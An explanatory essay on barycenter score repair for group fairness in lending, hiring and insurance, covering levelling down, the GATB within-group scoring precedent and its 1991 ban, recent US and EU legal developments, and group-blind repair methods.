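Zehlike and colleagues use an extreme case to show how repair can treat equal raw scores differently. A college has two equally large groups of applicants, one with scores from 0 to 0.5 and the other with scores from 0.5 to 1. After full repair, both groups' scores run from 0.25 to 0.75. The best applicant in the lower group and the worst in the higher group both had raw scores of about 0.5, but repair moves the first to 0.75 and the second to 0.25. Zehlike and colleagues call this the price of group fairness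 and the reason affirmative action remains so contentious.

Charpentier and colleagues illustrate that older dispute with the views of two US Supreme Court justices. In 1978 Harry Blackmun wrote that "in order to treat some persons equally, we must treat them differently". In 2007 John Roberts took the opposite view, that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. Critics of affirmative action usually argue that only individuals, not groups, can have a claim to compensation, or that society should distribute goods by merit.

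### When equal scores mean different things

Defenders of repair can reply that equal raw scores may not mean the same thing in both groups. Suppose again that the model scores everyone in B 10 points too low. A raw score of 60 then means a 70% chance of repayment in B and a 60% chance in A. The repair puts a person from B and a person from A with this score 11.5 points apart, which is close to the true difference of 10. Correcting the model would still be better because it would take no points from A.

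This reply fails if a raw score of 60 means a 60% chance of repaying in both groups. With a threshold of 60 for repaired scores, the lender rejects people in group A with a 63% chance of repaying and accepts people in group B with a 51% chance. A defender of the repair would then have to argue that these chances reflect past injustice, that the recorded outcomes are biased, or that the model's mistakes harm one group more than the other.

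### Who loses points

Another objection is that repair achieves equality partly by making the better-scoring group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. With population weights, the total points that A loses equal the total that B gains, but the same isn't true of the lender's acceptances. If the threshold stays at 60, the lender accepts about 11 fewer people from A per 100 applicants and only about 6 more from B, so nearly half of the acceptances that A loses go to nobody. The lender can avoid this by lowering the threshold to about 58.5, which restores the original acceptance rate. If the number of places is fixed, as in many college admissions, every place that A loses goes to B, and the dispute is only about who should have it.

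The losses within A are also uneven. Someone in A with a raw score of 80 loses 1.5 points, while someone with 40 loses 7.5, because the gap between the groups is widest among low scorers. If A's low scorers are mostly poor, a repair for ethnic origin lowers scores the most for people who are disadvantaged in another way.

Members of a subgroup within the lower-scoring group can lose points too. Suppose A and B are equally large and A's scores are spread evenly from 50 to 70. Half of B's scores are spread evenly from 30 to 40, and the other half from 70 to 80. Full repair takes 5 points from everyone in B's stronger half and gives 5 points to everyone in A's upper half. Zehlike and colleagues suggest splitting such a group in two and repairing the stronger part less, but this requires the lender to know about the subgroups and have enough data on each.

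The same thing can happen to a whole group that does unexpectedly well. If B's average rose to 65 one year and the spreads stayed the same, refitted maps would lower B's scores by 3.5 points on average and raise A's by 1.5. Zehlike and colleagues point to an earlier ranking method that avoids this. It guarantees the protected group a minimum share of the top places and changes nothing if the group already exceeds that share. However, such a rule openly favours one group, and anti-discrimination law also protects members of the advantaged group.

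### A precedent in employment testing

In the 1980s the US Employment Service referred job seekers to employers based on their scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test of cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor skills. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so the service reported each person's percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and other. Employers saw the percentile but not the group. A National Academies committee reviewed this practice in 1989 in *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a score of 70.

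Scoring people by within-group percentile is almost the same procedure as barycenter repair. The percentile is the person's rank F_s(x) multiplied by 100, and full repair only converts that rank into a score. An employer who took the top 50 candidates would therefore choose the same people under either method, provided that both used the same reference samples.

The committee based its case for the adjustment on the test's mistakes. Test scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with job performance, so many capable people failed, and more of them came from the lower-scoring groups. The committee illustrated this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, using arbitrary cut-offs for the test and for good work. It could not argue that the test underrated Black workers, because supervisors rated them, if anything, slightly lower than white workers with the same score, although the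 samples were small and the ratings may have been biased.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 15% | 50% |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 45% | 17% |
| Share of those passing who were poor workers | 13% | 38% |

In the first two rows, the test's mistakes favour white carpenters. The last row supports the opposite complaint, because Black carpenters who passed were more likely to be poor workers than white carpenters who passed. The committee concluded that a fair test's errors should at least not fall more heavily on groups already harmed by discrimination.

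This argument for full repair is strongest when the score is a poor predictor of performance. Suppose the groups' average test scores are m standard deviations apart, and scores predict performance equally well in both groups, with correlation r. The groups' average performance then differs by rm. Comparing workers with equal performance removes r × rm of the gap in test scores, leaving (1 − r²)m, which is the size of adjustment the argument supports. If r = 0.3 and m = 1, the remaining gap is 0.91, so closing the whole gap is nearly right. If the test is perfect, no gap remains and the argument supports no adjustment.

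The committee also estimated the cost of adjustment if employers received the top 20% of majority applicants. One set of estimates assumes that the test predicts equally well for both groups, and the other that it slightly overrates minority applicants.

| Referral by | Correlation with performance, equal prediction | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance, slight overrating | Minority applicants referred |
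|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Percentile within group | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Score adjusted by (1 − r²)m | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

The loss of predictive power matters little to an employer who takes one applicant in three, but more to one with 10 or 20 candidates for each job. The committee recommended continuing score adjustments in some form, but warned that employers might assume that equal reported scores meant equal raw scores or equal expected performance. Barycenter repair carries the same risk, because repaired scores are no longer calibrated within each group.

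### The 1991 ban

William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, considered within-group scoring intentional racial discrimination. Congress ended the practice with the bipartisan Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), those who select or refer job applicants may not adjust test scores, set different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

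Barycenter repair of a hiring test adjusts scores in this way. An employer could not avoid the ban by keeping the raw scores and requiring 63.9 from A and 50.9 from B, because the ban also covers using different cut-offs. The statute makes no exception for small or mathematically optimal adjustments. It is less clear whether every score from a hiring algorithm counts as a "test". The ban covers only hiring and promotion, so it does not apply to credit or insurance.

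The same section of the Code allows claims of disparate impact. If a hiring practice disadvantages one group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer cannot show this, it may have to abandon a test whose scores it is not allowed to repair.

Zehlike and colleagues argue that an organisation has more freedom while it is designing a test, before any candidate has a result. They cite US legal scholars, including Bent, and Barocas and Selbst, who discuss this distinction for algorithms. On this view, a developer could repair the scores in the training data and then apply the resulting model to everyone in the same way.

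Illinois tried an early version of this approach with its licensing tests for insurance agents. Under a legal settlement, the test makers preferred questions on which the shares of Black and white candidates answering correctly differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. The National Academies report that the gap in overall results had narrowed only modestly after three years. The test makers had few questions to choose from, because questions were replaced often and had to meet detailed rules on content.

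### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has since directed federal policy away from disparate-impact claims through an April 2025 executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional because it pushes organisations to rebalance outcomes by race. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provision for employment remains in force.

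In June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to withdraw its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC also planned to rescind parts of its guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, and projected a final decision for November 2026. A repair level chosen to reach a ratio of 0.8 may therefore lose its official basis. Such tests are in any case limited measures of bias, according to Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (2026), partly because the result depends on who counts as an applicant.

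For lenders, the larger change came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 it removed the "effects test" from its rules and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July (CFPB, 2026).

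A lender now has less reason under this act to repair its scores, and no clear permission to use race or sex in doing so. The act still prohibits treating applicants differently because of their group, as a separate score map for each group does.

The Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims survive the change under the Fair Housing Act, which covers residential mortgages, and under state laws. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that lenders are contesting that state's rule. They argue that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

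The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the CFPB from the other side on 29 October 2026, suing to overturn its rule. Rouzer (2026) describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

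### European law, and what the methods' authors claim

Indirect discrimination is the EU legal term for disparate impact. Zehlike and colleagues report that legal scholars presume indirect discrimination when a group's chance of selection is less than 75% of the favoured group's, compared with 80% in the US. In the running example, a repair level of 0.76 brings this ratio to 75% at a threshold of 60. An organisation with a lower ratio can still defend its procedure by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

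The EU's Court of Justice also limits how far an organisation may go to help a group. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic and unconditional preference for candidates because of a protected characteristic. Under *Marschall* (1997) and *Badeck* (2000), preference can be lawful when the selection also considers each candidate's circumstances. Zehlike and colleagues argue that their repair can meet this standard because it starts from each person's qualifications, imposes no fixed quota and lets the user choose the repair level. They add that a human must make the final decision and be free to overrule the score.

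This argument depends heavily on the human reviewer, because once someone has chosen the repair level, the maps apply automatically to everyone in a group. A reviewer who almost always follows the score adds little individual assessment. Zehlike and colleagues make a similar claim about US law, citing the Supreme Court's 2016 *Fisher* decision on college admissions. The Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, so American colleges can no longer safely rely on that claim.

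In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not base prices on sex. European Commission guidelines still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, if they are true risk factors in their own right. Zehlike and colleagues present full repair as a straightforward way to comply, because it gives men and women the same distribution of risk scores.

But similar people can still pay different prices when the groups' distributions are equal. Suppose an insurer rescaled the predictions in Charpentier and colleagues' French data so that men and women had the same average. A woman and a man who each had a predicted 8.5% chance of a claim would then pay premiums based on chances of about 9.0% and 8.2%. If the original model did not use sex, the correction would introduce the kind of difference that the ruling forbids. Barycenter repair has the same problem because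 it also needs the customer's sex to set the price. Demographic parity therefore does not necessarily satisfy *Test-Achats*.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This exception suits a developer studying a model's errors more than a lender who needs every new applicant's ethnic origin to compute a repaired score.

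In their later paper on FAIM, which mixes calibration with balance between groups, Zehlike and colleagues claim the method may help organisations meet their duties in credit scoring and criminal justice, and under the AI Act. They also mention the Digital Markets Act, which requires large online platforms to rank products fairly. They reason that the law usually balances competing interests instead of prescribing one fairness measure. This supports using an adjustable method, but it doesn't show that a court would accept any particular setting.

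### Repair without knowing each person's group

Many organisations do not know which groups their applicants belong to. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex, with exceptions for testing compliance. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, therefore propose a single rule for everyone that can be fitted and used without knowing any individual's group, but it needs the distribution of scores in each group of the wider population, for example from a census.

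Let p_i be the share of all applicants with raw score i, and p_A,i and p_B,i the shares within the two groups. Define

V_i = (p_A,i − p_B,i) / p_i,

which is positive for scores that are more common in A and negative for those more common in B. If the plan moves a share γ_ij of all applicants from raw score i to new score j, the groups end up with equal distributions exactly when

Σ_i γ_ij V_i = 0 for every new score j.

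Each new score must therefore come from a balanced mix of raw scores typical of A and raw scores typical of B. Sorting can't enforce this, even with one score per person. Zhou and Mareček use entropic regularisation, but an ordinary linear program would also work on a small grid.

The rule treats equal raw scores equally, but it can lose much of the information in them. Suppose two equally large groups have three possible scores. In A, 20% score low, 40% middle and 40% high. In B, 40% score low, 40% middle and 20% high. The condition then requires the plan to give low and high scorers exactly the same chances of each new score. The plan can treat only the middle scorers differently, because middle scores are equally common in both groups. More generally, a single rule that keeps everyone in their original order can't make unequal distributions equal. Zhou and Mareček also offer a partial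 repair, which allows a limited imbalance at each new score and so preserves more information.

Their method splits each record into weighted copies with different new scores. A lender who needs one score per person would have to draw a copy at random, as with del Barrio and colleagues' split repair, so two people with equal raw scores could still receive different decisions.

The method assumes that applicants are an unbiased sample of the population behind the group distributions. If a lender attracts members of B with unusually high scores, the census figures will be wrong for its applicants and the repair will not achieve parity. In France, where even the census does not record ethnic origin, the necessary figures may not exist. Zhou and Mareček suggest collecting them in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under supervision.

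A group-blind rule avoids giving two people different score maps because of their race or sex. A court might still object to its purpose, since the lender designed it to change the groups' results.

### Use in practice

No lender, insurer, employer or court can be confirmed to use barycenter repair in live decisions. Charpentier and colleagues used real motor insurance records in a study, but did not set customers' premiums. The FAIM researchers used data from Zalando, where several of them worked, but do not report that the shop changed its rankings.

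Besides EquiPy, developers can use Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation.WassersteinBarycenter*, an open-source version of Chzhen and colleagues' method. It takes a model's predictions and two lists of who belongs to each group, and it needs these lists again to repair new scores. Its documentation describes the fitting step as computing parameters for "calibrated equalized odds", a different method. This is probably a copying error, but users should check on simulated data that the repaired distributions match.

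The GATB remains the clearest example of this kind of repair in practice. Its reference groups were samples of people already working in the jobs, not of applicants, so even a correct calculation did not guarantee equal referral rates.
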